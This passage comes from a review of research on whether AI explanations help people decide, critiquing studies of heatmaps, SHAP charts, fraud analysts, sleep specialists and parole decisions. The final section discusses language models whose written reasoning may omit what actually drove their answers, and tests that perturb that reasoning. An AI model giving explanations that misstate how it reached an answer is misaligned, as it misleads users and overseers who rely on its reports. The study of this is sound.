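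The comparison with the explanation-only group is less fair. Chatbot users had about six more minutes of practice and were told to find out what the explanation could and could not show. The suggested questions also resembled the quiz questions. One was whether the chart showed the most important factors for this applicant or for all applicants, and a quiz question was whether a given factor was the most important for all applicants. The system's descriptions of each method also included the misreadings from the interviews, which the quiz tested. The gains show that people can learn these particular limits in 15 minutes, but the gains may be smaller for chatbot users who are not prompted to look for limits.

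No group used a chatbot that supplied the right explanation without stating the limit of the first one. The researchers left out this group because the interviews had already shown the approach to be unreliable, but nine interviews are weak evidence for that. Without this group, the experiment cannot show whether step three is necessary. The paper also describes the Navigator as correcting misreadings, but the experiment cannot show this because the researchers did not measure what participants believed before they used the chatbot. The Navigator may instead have prevented misreadings from forming. Participants took the test immediately after using the chatbot, and it used the same kind of chart and did not ask them to make a decision.

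In a manual check, the system picked the right tool for 83 of 100 user questions. The researchers did not report a similar check of its statements about scope. Those statements matter more here, because a chatbot that misstates a limit would lead users to the misreading it is meant to prevent.

Users' ratings would not have revealed most of the benefit. Participants found the explanations about equally easy to understand in all three conditions, even though their ability to recognise unanswerable questions had more than doubled. With SHAP, participants who learned only about the limits rated the explanation as less detailed than those without a chatbot did. That rating was reasonable, but a company that judged its explanations by user satisfaction might conclude that it should not tell users about their limits.

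### Biased readers or incomplete explanations

Researchers disagree about what causes these errors. Some attribute them to readers, who overestimate their own understanding, as Chromik and colleagues argue, or look for confirmation of what they already think, as some participants did with the dashboard. That would be a reason to train people to question their own reading of an explanation. Others attribute the errors to explanations that leave out what people need to know to interpret them, which would be a reason to change what the explanations show.

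The effect of stating the limit favours the second diagnosis. A few minutes with a chatbot made people much better at recognising what one kind of chart cannot show, but are unlikely to have made them less biased in general. The errors also depended on the explanation. Only three of the nine interviewees tried to infer an action from the SHAP chart, while all nine inferred importance from the ICE curves. A general tendency to overestimate one's understanding would not predict that difference.

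But omission can't mean only that the explanation lacked a description of how it worked. In the 2023 study, the text beside the decision surface said that the map varied two features and kept the rest unchanged. It follows that the map can't rank all seven features, but about three quarters of people didn't make that inference. In 2026, a chatbot helped people by drawing the conclusion for them when it answered their questions. Xuan and colleagues take a middle position, that misreading arises when an explanation hides something and the reader fills the gap with an assumption. This fits their data but understates how often people fill the gap even when the relevant fact is in front of them.

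In the word-highlighting experiments, by contrast, the colours gave participants everything they needed for their ratings. A reader who rates a long word as more important than a short one of the same colour is misreading information the explanation does contain, so a statement of the explanation's limits would not correct her.

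## Controlled experiments on decisions made with explanations

To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers usually compare three conditions. Some participants decide alone, some see the AI's output, and some see the output with an explanation. The difference in performance between the last two conditions measures the explanation's effect.

A behavioural value near zero may mean that the explanation was uninformative or that participants misread it, but they may also have understood it and kept to their own opinion, or already known everything it had to offer. A positive value is ambiguous too, because an explanation can improve decisions just by getting people to follow a good AI more often. On yes-or-no questions,

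accuracy = m × A + (1 − m) × (1 − W)

where m is the AI's accuracy, A is the share of its right answers that people agree with, and W is the share of its wrong answers that they agree with. In this invented example, the AI is right 80% of the time:

| Participants see | A | W | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's output only | 70% | 60% | 64% |
| Output and explanation X | 85% | 75% | 73% |
| Output and explanation Y | 80% | 55% | 73% |

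Both explanations raise accuracy by nine points, so an experiment that reports only accuracy can't distinguish them. Explanation X makes people agree more with everything the AI says, while Y makes them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If the AI were right only half the time, the same changes in behaviour would add nothing under X but 7.5 points under Y.

### What the experiments show on average

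*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experimental studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. One experiment can produce several effect sizes because it can test several conditions. A later paper, *Explanations are a Means to an End*, mistakenly refers to 370 studies, and another refers to 74, which may be the number of publications. The distinction between studies and effect sizes matters because effect sizes from the same experiment share a task, an AI and often a control group, so they are not independent evidence.

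On average across the studies, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. About half of the studies provided explanations, which did not significantly improve decisions, according to Guo and colleagues' summary. The average combines tasks where an explanation could have helped a great deal with tasks where it could hardly have helped. Studies with and without explanations also differ in other ways, such as the AI's accuracy, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than a single experiment that assigns explanations at random.

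A human–AI team achieves what researchers call synergy, or complementary performance, when it outperforms both the person and the AI working alone. This is also a harder test than outperforming the person. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most reported benefits for human–AI teams. This is consistent with the meta-analysis, because the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently, and a team can do better than the doctor but worse than the AI. The review covers collaboration in general, so it is not evidence about explanations in particular.

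### How a random heatmap improved decisions

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The genuine reviews came from a travel website, and paid writers wrote the fake ones. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each. The AI was a linear classifier. The heatmap explanation coloured the ten words with the largest weights in each review, without showing whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "fake". The example-based explanation showed the genuine review and the fake review most similar to the one being judged.

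| Participants saw the review and | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| nothing else | 51.1% |
| the AI's answer | 61.9% |
| the AI's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| the AI's answer and a heatmap | 72.5% |
| the AI's answer and a statement that the AI was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The AI alone scored 87%, so every group would have done better by always following it.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed this experiment and estimated the behavioural value of three kinds of explanation. Heatmaps raised accuracy by 0.10 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.13), examples by 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11), and heatmaps that coloured randomly chosen words by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10). The comparison group appears to be the people who saw only the AI's answer, since the first two gains match the differences in the table. Those people were not told how accurate the AI was.

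A random heatmap contains nothing about how the model works. It could still help because it made people follow the AI more, and the AI was usually right. If people agree with an AI's right and wrong answers equally often, the formula above becomes

accuracy = 0.13 + 0.74 × agreement

for an AI that is right 87% of the time. People with random heatmaps agreed with the AI on 73.4% of reviews, which would give an accuracy of 67%. Their actual accuracy was about 69%. People with real heatmaps agreed on 78.7%, which would give 71%, and they scored 72.5%. Working backwards from those last two figures, they agreed with about 79% of the AI's right answers and 74% of its wrong ones. More agreement across the board therefore accounts for most of what the heatmaps achieved.

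Lai and Tan conclude that people got something of value from the real weights, because real heatmaps increased agreement more than random ones did. That is possible, but a heatmap that colours sensible-looking words may simply be more persuasive. A larger gap between agreement with right predictions and agreement with wrong ones would be better evidence. This gap was statistically significant with the random heatmaps but not with the real ones. But only about 42 of the 320 reviews had a wrong prediction, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

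Two other results show that the participants' accuracy depended little on correct interpretation. People who saw a heatmap without the AI's answer did only slightly better than people with no help. One participant said he looked for "my" and "I" because they had appeared often in the fake review used for training. Lai and Tan suspect that the heatmaps might not have helped at all without the training reviews.

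Lai and Tan also told some participants, falsely, that the AI was only 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Even people who read "50%" followed the AI more often and scored higher than people who were given no figure. Anyone who believed and understood that number would have ignored the AI and scored about 51%, so these participants did better because they misread a false statement. When Lai and Tan added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", agreement fell by about 10 points and accuracy by about 7, back to roughly the level of people who saw only the AI's answer.

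The reanalysis also estimates that the examples and real heatmaps alone held 40% to 50% of the value that an ideal reader could get from the reviews, while the decisions people made without explanations held only about 20%. Guo and colleagues see this as consistent with the gains, because people who were poor at spotting fakes had plenty to learn. But if the comparison group saw the AI's answers, most of the information missing from its decisions was already on the screen. Those people needed a reason to rely on the AI, and a random heatmap was enough to give them one.

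### Explanations that repeat what people know

The other experiment in the reanalysis comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by Bansal and colleagues (2021). Participants judged whether reviews of books or beer were positive or negative. The control group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw highlighted words, chosen in one of four ways: by experts, by the AI in support of its answer, by the AI in support of both possible answers, or by a rule that switched between the last two.

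None of the explanations helped much. Their effects on accuracy ranged from a gain of one percentage point to a loss of two. The two-point loss was the clearest effect and occurred when people reading beer reviews saw highlights for both answers (95% interval −3 to −1 points).

For book reviews, highlights supporting the AI's answer held, on their own, about half of the available information about the right answer. Yet an ideal agent who already had people's unaided decisions would have gained almost nothing from most of the highlights. Most people can tell whether a review is positive by reading it, and colouring the word "delicious" adds little. Training people to interpret the highlights would not have fixed this redundancy.

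Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the failure if the researchers had used it beforehand. They recommend running a pilot without explanations, then choosing the explanation that adds most to people's decisions. The advice is sensible, but the evidence that the method can predict failure comes from two experiments whose results were already known. The near-zero figure also doesn't include any help the highlights might have given people in reading the review itself.

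### Explaining what the AI adds to a person's judgement

In the deepfake experiment discussed earlier, by contrast, the AI's predictions contained far more of the available information than people's unaided judgements. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, estimate the shares at about 65% and 15%. After people saw the predictions, their revised judgements still contained only about 30%, so much of the information in the predictions went unused.

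The paper proposes an explanation, ILIV-SHAP, to direct people to what they are missing. Where SHAP divides up a prediction's distance from the average, ILIV-SHAP divides up the value that the prediction adds to a person's own judgement. ILIV stands for instance-level agent-complementary information value. For cases in which the AI predicts v, it is

ILIV(v′) = r(v′, D) − r(∅, D)

Here D is the person's own decision, r(v′, D) is the average payoff of an ideal agent who knows D and believes that the AI predicted v′, and r(∅, D) is that agent's payoff when it knows only D. The value is highest when v′ equals the real prediction v, because a mistaken belief about the prediction can't help. The calculation follows SHAP but measures how much each newly revealed feature changes ILIV(v′), where v′ is the prediction expected from the features revealed so far.

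To test it, the researchers asked 421 people in the United States to estimate house prices in Ames, Iowa. Each person estimated 12 prices alone and then revised them after seeing an AI's predictions. Participants saw six features of each house, but the researchers disguised two, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" with rescaled values. One AI used all six features, so it had information that participants couldn't use. The other used only the four that participants could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that both were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%.

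Participants saw either no explanation, SHAP values alone, or SHAP values with the features that scored high on ILIV-SHAP highlighted. The researchers had computed those scores from an earlier group's estimates. The table shows how many percentage points the average error fell when participants revised their estimates.

| | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with ILIV-SHAP highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
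| AI with all six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| AI with four features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

With the six-feature AI, the highlights reduced error by about one point more than either alternative, and both differences were statistically significant. With the four-feature AI, the highlights did about one point worse, but the paper's abstract mentions only the gain. A designer considering the method therefore needs to know in advance whether the AI has much to add.

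SHAP values alone made no visible difference with either AI. The experiment also gives little support to the paper's other hypothesis, that an AI with more complementary information leads to better joint decisions. The six-feature AI did slightly better when averaged over the explanations (6.24 against 5.96 points), but the difference was not significant, and the four-feature AI did slightly better in the groups without highlights.

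These differences are also less certain than they look. The significance tests count every estimate separately, so 70 participants in one group become 840 observations. But one person's estimates tend to be similar, so the real margins of error are wider. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept, since they built the missing information into the task.

The highlights may also be easy to misread. The instructions described them as marking features where the model gets a significant amount of information that complements a human's. Suppose that an average house costs $100,000, and that this one is worth $20,000 more for its size and $20,000 more for its materials. People can judge size but not materials, so they guess $120,000, and only the information about materials would be new to them. But the only thing the ILIV-SHAP formula uses about a feature is the change it makes to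 the prediction. Size and materials make the same change, so they get the same score. A reader who saw size highlighted and concluded that she had misjudged it would be wrong.

### Wrong explanations beside correct advice

A model can give a correct answer but explain it incorrectly. Morrison and colleagues (2024) deliberately created this situation in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, where 136 people identified bird species with an AI that sometimes gave incorrect explanations for correct advice. The incorrect explanations affected how much people relied on the AI and how well they did with it, and the effects depended on how much people knew about birds.

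In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) gave 160 people a similar task with architectural styles and also tested them after taking the AI away. Wrong explanations hurt performance while people were using the AI. People were also worse at the task on their own afterwards, because they had picked up faulty ways of recognising a style.

The later test matters because correct advice can hide a misunderstanding. For example, an AI might correctly label a building Gothic but wrongly give its round arches as the reason. Someone who believes that explanation will still score perfectly as long as the AI labels every building correctly and she follows its labels. Her false belief will show only when she has to classify buildings without the AI.

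In Lai and Tan's study, people with random heatmaps gave more correct answers than those who saw only the AI's answer, but some may have come to believe that the coloured words were signs of a fake review. Lai and Tan did not test their participants without the AI afterwards.

### Must an explanation let people check the answer?

Some explanations make an answer easy to check. If an AI says that a contract allows early termination and quotes the clause, a reader can confirm it in seconds. Highlighting words in a hotel review doesn't let a reader check the AI's answer in this way. Fok and Weld (2024) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps only if it lets the decision-maker verify the AI's recommendation, and that this is why explanations rarely enable people and AI together to outperform either alone.

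Guo and colleagues reply that this overlooks statistical connections between the explanation, the prediction and the facts of the case. An explanation can be useful without revealing the answer if it goes along with the AI being right or wrong. Suppose a radiologist is right 75% of the time on every kind of scan. On 20% of scans, the AI's heatmap falls outside the lungs, and there the AI is right only 40% of the time. On the others it is right 95% of the time. Always following the AI gives

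0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.84

If she uses her own judgement whenever the heatmap falls outside the lungs, she reaches

0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.91

She does better than she or the AI would alone, and she has not verified a single diagnosis.

The example shows that verification, in the narrow sense of being able to confirm the answer itself, isn't necessary in principle. Fok and Weld could answer that she has verified how far to trust each prediction, but if verification is defined that broadly, the two sides hardly disagree.

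Fok and Weld's observation about practice is harder to dismiss. In the hotel-review experiment, explanations improved decisions without letting anyone verify an answer, but the participants still did worse than the AI alone. The radiologist also needs to know that a heatmap highlighting areas outside the lungs is a bad sign. She could learn this from experience, but only if she finds out which diagnoses were right.

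*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the experiments in the meta-analysis and finds that most never told participants whether their decisions had been correct. Explanations combined with such feedback were associated with better results than either the person or the AI achieved alone, and explanations without it were associated with worse ones. The paper calls the evidence tentative and recommends experiments that vary feedback directly, since studies that provide it may differ in other ways. If the pattern holds, the typical experiment tests explanations while giving people little chance to learn what the explanations mean.

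### A parole experiment with positive results

Explanations can also serve purposes other than accuracy, such as fairness. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chart of an AI's racial bias would lead people to make fairer parole decisions. Forty-eight people without legal training, half of them Black and half white, made decisions about invented candidates based on real criminal records. The researchers paired each record with every combination of race and sex, so that neither was related to the record or to whether the person had re-offended. This is a strength of the study because any difference in how participants treated the groups could not come from differences in the records.

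Participants made decisions alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI was, in which direction, and how much each feature contributed. There was no actual AI. The recommendations were right exactly half the time, and random numbers determined the charts, so neither indicated whether a candidate would re-offend.

The main measure was the gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates, or on men and women, ignoring which group came out ahead. The gaps shrank at each step, and Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people fairer. But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and small numbers of decisions produce large gaps by chance. An unbiased person who judges three of four Black candidates correctly and two of four white ones already has a gap of 25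 points. For someone who is right with probability p and judges k candidates from each group, the average gap from chance alone is roughly

0.8 × √( 2p(1 − p) / k )

The last row of the table applies this formula with p = 0.6, about the accuracy that participants achieved.

| | Alone | With recommendation | With recommendation and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
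| Gap by race (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap by sex (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected from chance (points) | 28 | 20 | 14 |

Every observed gap is slightly smaller than the gap expected from people with no bias. The decline is therefore not evidence that the charts reduced bias, or that participants were biased to begin with. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation they ran before the study showed no significant problem with the unequal numbers, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation.

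The study's other positive result has a similar weakness. When participants denied parole, they were reportedly right 45% of the time alone, 53% with recommendations and 63% with charts. Half the candidates had re-offended, so a group that is right on 60% of all its decisions must be right on more than half of its denials. The 45% therefore can't be the accuracy of all the group's denials taken together. It is probably an average of each participant's percentage, which can vary widely by chance when someone denies parole to only two or three people.

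Participants seemed to take in some of what the charts displayed. They correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, though they rated the version with charts the hardest to use. It is still unclear whether the charts changed anyone's decisions, but the existing data could help answer that. The researchers could recalculate the gaps from eight decisions per person in each condition, one for each combination of race, sex and re-offending, so that chance would contribute about equally to all three.

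## Studies with professionals in realistic work

The participants in the parole experiment had no legal training, and most of the other decision experiments relied on online workers. Professionals know things about their work that no explanation contains, and their employers judge them on speed and the consequences of their mistakes as well as accuracy. Studies with professionals are rare. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites reviews in which only about 5% of evaluations tested explanations with the intended users on the real task.

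Realistic studies have less control and smaller samples. One of the studies below had eight sleep specialists, two had the same three fraud analysts, and the largest had 37 participants, five of them professionals. With so few people, researchers usually have everyone work under every condition, so practice or differences between cases can look like an effect of the explanation. Volunteers may also not be typical of their profession. Kraft and colleagues report that many experts refused to take part, mainly because they feared that AI would replace them or that their knowledge would become public.

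### Two fraud studies with the same analysts

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, worked with three professional fraud analysts at an online retailer. The analysts first reviewed transactions using only the transaction data, then with a model's fraud score as well, and finally with the score and an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter (another attribution method). They were slowest but most accurate with the data alone. Adding the score made them faster but much less accurate, and adding the explanations restored some of the lost accuracy.

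In one study, five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in blood oxygen better with a model and SHAP explanations than without either. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, criticise this earlier study for not also testing the anaesthetists with the model alone.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the fraud study with the same retailer and the same three analysts, but made the task more realistic:

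| | 2021 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Share of transactions that were fraudulent | 50%, by resampling | 15%, the real share |
| Main measure | Accuracy | Money lost through wrong decisions |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Transactions per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 with | 500 |
| Placebo explanations | None | Randomly chosen features; irrelevant facts |
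| Questions after each decision | Only about the explanations | The same in every condition |

The new measure, percent dollar regret, reflects the fact that mistakes differ in cost. Declining a genuine order may lose the sale and sometimes the customer, which the researchers valued at 0.8 times the order on average. Approving a fraudulent order costs three times its value. They also assumed that a genuine customer's future business is worth three times the current order, so

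regret = (0.8 × genuine orders declined + 3 × frauds approved) / (4 × all genuine orders)

with every quantity in dollars. They assumed that senior analysts always decide correctly but take ten minutes.

| Analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67 |
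| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 66 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 58 |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56 |
| Data, score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62 |

None of the real explanations significantly changed regret, accuracy or the share of transactions that analysts escalated. SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per decision. The placebo explanations led to similar decisions.

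### Which changes mattered

The model's score raised analysts' accuracy by about six points but barely affected their regret, because it led them to decline fewer genuine orders but not to approve fewer costly frauds. Accuracy is a particularly poor measure here because 85% of the transactions were genuine. Someone who approved every transaction would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But by the formula above, that person's regret would have been about 13% if fraudulent and genuine orders had the same average value, which is higher than the analysts' regret.

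But the new measure can't be why the benefit of explanations disappeared, because accuracy didn't improve either. The change in the share of fraud is a more likely reason, though reweighting the results isn't enough to account for the difference. If we reweight the 2024 results as if half the transactions had been fraudulent, accuracy is about 69% with the score and 64% to 65% with the explanations, so the explanations look worse. The analysts may have behaved differently when half the cases were fraudulent. They may also have changed with experience, or the 2021 gain may have been partly luck. The researchers changed the share of fraud, the analysts' options and the sample size together, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these mattered.

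The second study doesn't prove that the explanations were useless. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so chance could easily produce a ten-point difference in the share caught. The order of the conditions was also fixed, with SHAP the first explanation and the placebos last, so the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful charts before they saw the placebos.

We also don't know whether the explanations lacked information or the analysts failed to use it. The retailer's system automatically approves low-risk orders and declines high-risk ones, so the analysts mostly see cases where the model is unsure. Explaining an uncertain score may reveal little about fraud, even to someone who uses the explanation perfectly. Neither study estimated how well such a person would do. In interviews, the analysts asked for information on how the highlighted features had related to past decisions,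 which the attributions didn't provide.

### Eight versions of the same chart

The fraud studies compared different explanation methods. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, instead compared eight versions of one method, the Shapley value. Its calculation reveals features one at a time, and the versions differ in what they substitute for the features that are still hidden, or "absent".

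Suppose a fraud model adds 5 points of risk for each purchase made with a card that day, and one card has three purchases. If the stand-in is zero purchases, the attribution is +15. If it is the average for all cards, which is four, the attribution is −5. If it is the average for low-risk cards, which is one, the attribution is +10. All three attributions are faithful to the model, but they compare the card with different stand-ins. An analyst would be wrong to conclude from the −5 that fewer purchases would have meant a higher risk.

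The researchers used data on maternal health, credit risk, income, home-equity loans and card fraud, with two kinds of model for each. The 37 participants completed 3,735 case reviews, all in the same interface. It showed the case data, the model's score, bars for the four features with the largest attributions, and short written reasons derived from them. Some cases had no explanation. Participants judged whether each case was a risk, then rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong and the explanation as clear or confusing.

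The table gives odds ratios, which the researchers adjusted for differences between cases and participants. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

| What replaces an absent feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The average value | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
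| Any value in a set range, with equal probability (uniform) | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values taken together from real cases (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Values drawn separately for each feature (joint-marginal) | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from cases that match the features already revealed (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values from an altered case with a different output (counterfactual) | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
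| Values from cases with outputs in a chosen range (filtered conditional) | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but the uncertainty is large. If people were right 75% of the time without explanations, the 95% interval for their accuracy with the conditional version would run from about 67% to 81%, so a useful gain or a harmful loss is still possible.

Confidence rose most clearly with the average, conditional and counterfactual versions. An odds ratio of 1.5 to 1.6 means that people who would otherwise report strong confidence half the time would do so about 60% of the time with the explanation. The abstract's claim that explanations "consistently" increased confidence overstates the result. All eight estimates are above 1, but the uniform and marginal ones are too close to 1 to establish an increase.

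Better computed scores did not go with better ratings. The zero version had the best deletion score and the filtered conditional version had the best insertion score, but people found these two the least clear. In an analysis of individual cases, none of the computed scores had the expected positive association with clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. The sparsity result is weak evidence against short explanations because the chart always had four bars, so a sparser attribution made some bars longer relative to the others but did not give people less to read.

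Participants rated the chart's clarity but did not have to explain what a bar meant, so the ratings don't show whether they interpreted it correctly. Someone who took −5 to mean that fewer purchases would raise the risk could still find the chart clear. The paper calls all its participants analysts, but this is not mainly a study of professionals. About half reported high familiarity with machine learning, and two thirds had some experience with Shapley values.

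Five of the seven authors work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and Feedzai employees also co-wrote both earlier fraud studies. The results are too unfavourable to explanations to look like advertising, but the company's fraud data are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the part of the audit that uses them.

### Sleep specialists with an AI assistant

Kraft and colleagues studied eight professionals who mark arousals, or brief disruptions of sleep, in recordings of patients' brain activity and other signals. All had at least four years' experience in sleep diagnostics. Each scored about three hours of sleep under each of four conditions. The AI's suggestions were available either from the start or only as a check after manual scoring, with or without explanations. The order of the conditions varied between participants.

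Experts disagree widely about arousals, so the researchers used two reference standards. The first was clinical annotations of the kind used to train the AI, made by one expert per recording. The second was a consensus that combined those annotations with the participants' unaided scoring. The table shows the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false arousals. The results come from the two recordings that participants first scored by hand and combine assistance with and without explanations.

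| | Unaided specialists | Specialists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical annotations | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Consensus | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The specialists did better with the AI's help when judged against the clinical standard, but still worse than the AI alone. Against the consensus, the help made no difference on average, and the specialists' apparent lead over the AI was not statistically significant. With the AI's help, they found more of the arousals in the consensus but also marked more false ones. The AI had moved them towards the clinical standard, on which it was trained, and this is an improvement only if that standard is right. The consensus is also biased towards the unaided scores that went into it.

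None of this isolates the explanations. For that, Kraft and colleagues compared the conditions with and without them, using the clinical annotations:

| When the AI helped | Explanations | F1 with AI | F1 of AI alone | Ratio | Median minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | No | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 18 |
| From the start | Yes | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 36 |
| As a later check | No | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 38 |
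| As a later check | Yes | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 66 |

The headline result, an improvement of about 30% with explanations when the AI served as a later check, compares the ratios (0.90 with explanations and 0.69 without). The specialists' own F1 score was only about 13% higher with explanations. The rest of the improvement arises because the AI did worse on the recording used with explanations. When the AI helped from the start, the ratio was higher with explanations, but the specialists' own score was lower.

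Each condition also used a different patient's recording, which was the same for all eight specialists. An easier recording would therefore help everyone in that condition, whatever order the conditions came in. A fairer comparison subtracts each specialist's manual result on the same recording. Measured this way, checking with the AI raised scores by about 10 points with explanations and 5 without, where the score reflects how close the total number of arousals came to the clinical count. Neither gain was statistically significant.

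The finding about timing has the same problem. Specialists got closer to the clinical count than the AI alone did when they used it as a later check, but not when they had it from the start. However, the AI was easier to beat on the two recordings used for later checks, because it overcounted by 35% and 58% on those over the whole night and by only 10% and 13% on the other two.

Even if the explained version had clearly helped participants, the study could not have shown that explanations of the AI's reasoning were the cause. That version marked which signals had influenced each suggestion (attributions), but it also showed the AI's confidence at every moment and the threshold for making a suggestion, which are further outputs of the AI rather than explanations of its reasoning. Participants rated the confidence display as highly as the attributions. An experiment would need a condition with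 confidence but no attributions to separate their effects.

All eight participants said they fully understood the explanations, but the researchers did not test this. The researchers knew that their attribution method might distort some signals and wanted to see whether participants would notice. Participants did notice some oddities. One wrote that the AI used very different data from a human scorer, and another wanted it to give more weight to brain activity. Still, the eight participants rated their trust in the explained AI at 8.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 for the unexplained AI and 8.4 for confidence in their own manual scoring.

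### What rising confidence can mean

In the second fraud study, the analysts said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone and 24% with the score. Real explanations raised this share by more than ten further percentage points but did not measurably improve the decisions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues interpret a similar pattern in their audit as a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when it is wrong.

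Misinterpretation could cause this pattern, since an analyst may take a chart of what moved the score as evidence that the score is right and feel surer without good reason. But confidence can also rise without any misreading. Suppose someone is right 75% of the time but reports being 60% sure. If an explanation reassures her that the model used sensible information and she now reports 75%, her confidence has become more realistic, though her accuracy hasn't changed. The fraud study and the audit recorded confidence on scales of five and three levels rather than as probabilities, so we can't tell whether people became overconfident or less underconfident.

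Social pressure may also have raised participants' ratings, especially in the sleep study, where a moderator watched their screens and the instructions required them to engage with the explanations. People who know that researchers are interested in explanations may rate them generously. The accuracy estimates are also imprecise, so some of the added confidence could reflect a real improvement in accuracy that the studies were too small to detect.

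In the fraud study, analysts who saw placebo explanations, which showed random features or irrelevant facts, were about as confident as when they saw the score alone, so the mere presence of a chart doesn't explain why real explanations raised their confidence. They also rated the available information as worse with placebos than with no explanation, although the data and score were the same, so they were evidently judging whether the content was relevant. Lai and Tan's online workers, by contrast, followed the AI more often when they saw random heatmaps. The analysts' extra confidence with real explanations may therefore reflect the explanations' plausibility, which can mislead people even when they read the chart correctly.

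Higher confidence did not lead the analysts to escalate fewer cases either, so it may have had little effect on what they did. Showing automation bias would require evidence that explanations made people follow wrong advice more often. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues instead infer it from the gap between confidence and accuracy. They have released their case reviews, so others could check whether participants agreed with the model's mistakes more often when they saw an explanation. To find out whether misreading was the reason, researchers would also have to ask participants what they thought the explanation meant.

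## Explanations written by language models about their own answers

People can follow a written explanation without the training a fraud analyst needs to interpret a SHAP bar, but that ease can mislead them. A language model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, one likely word after another, with no guarantee that the reasons match the computation that produced the answer. Written reasons also tend to be general, so readers apply them to new cases.

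In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It said yes and explained that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, seldom eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to get there too, but it said the opposite. The explanation was factually correct, yet it would give the reader a false belief about how GPT-4 answers similar questions.

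### Before the answer or after it

In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out steps before its answer. Those steps are part of the input when it generates the answer, so they can influence it. A post-hoc justification can't have influenced the answer because the model writes it afterward.

Chain-of-thought looks like the better record of how a model reached its answer, but the steps may have had little effect on that answer. Something in the question may incline the model towards an answer, and the model may then write steps that lead there without mentioning that influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes one test, in which researchers working with Anthropic's Claude models cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same when a step changes, it probably didn't depend on that step.

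Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of the model's reasoning. A summary can omit an influence on the answer that the full reasoning mentioned, so evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

### Counterfactual simulatability

Chen and colleagues adapt counterfactual simulation to written explanations. Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation helps a reader infer the model's answers to related questions. An explanation that leaks the original answer gains no advantage from doing so, because the reader has to predict answers to different questions.

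The researchers compute two scores, using only the questions that the explanation settles:

precision = share of these questions on which the reader's inference matches the model's answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between these questions

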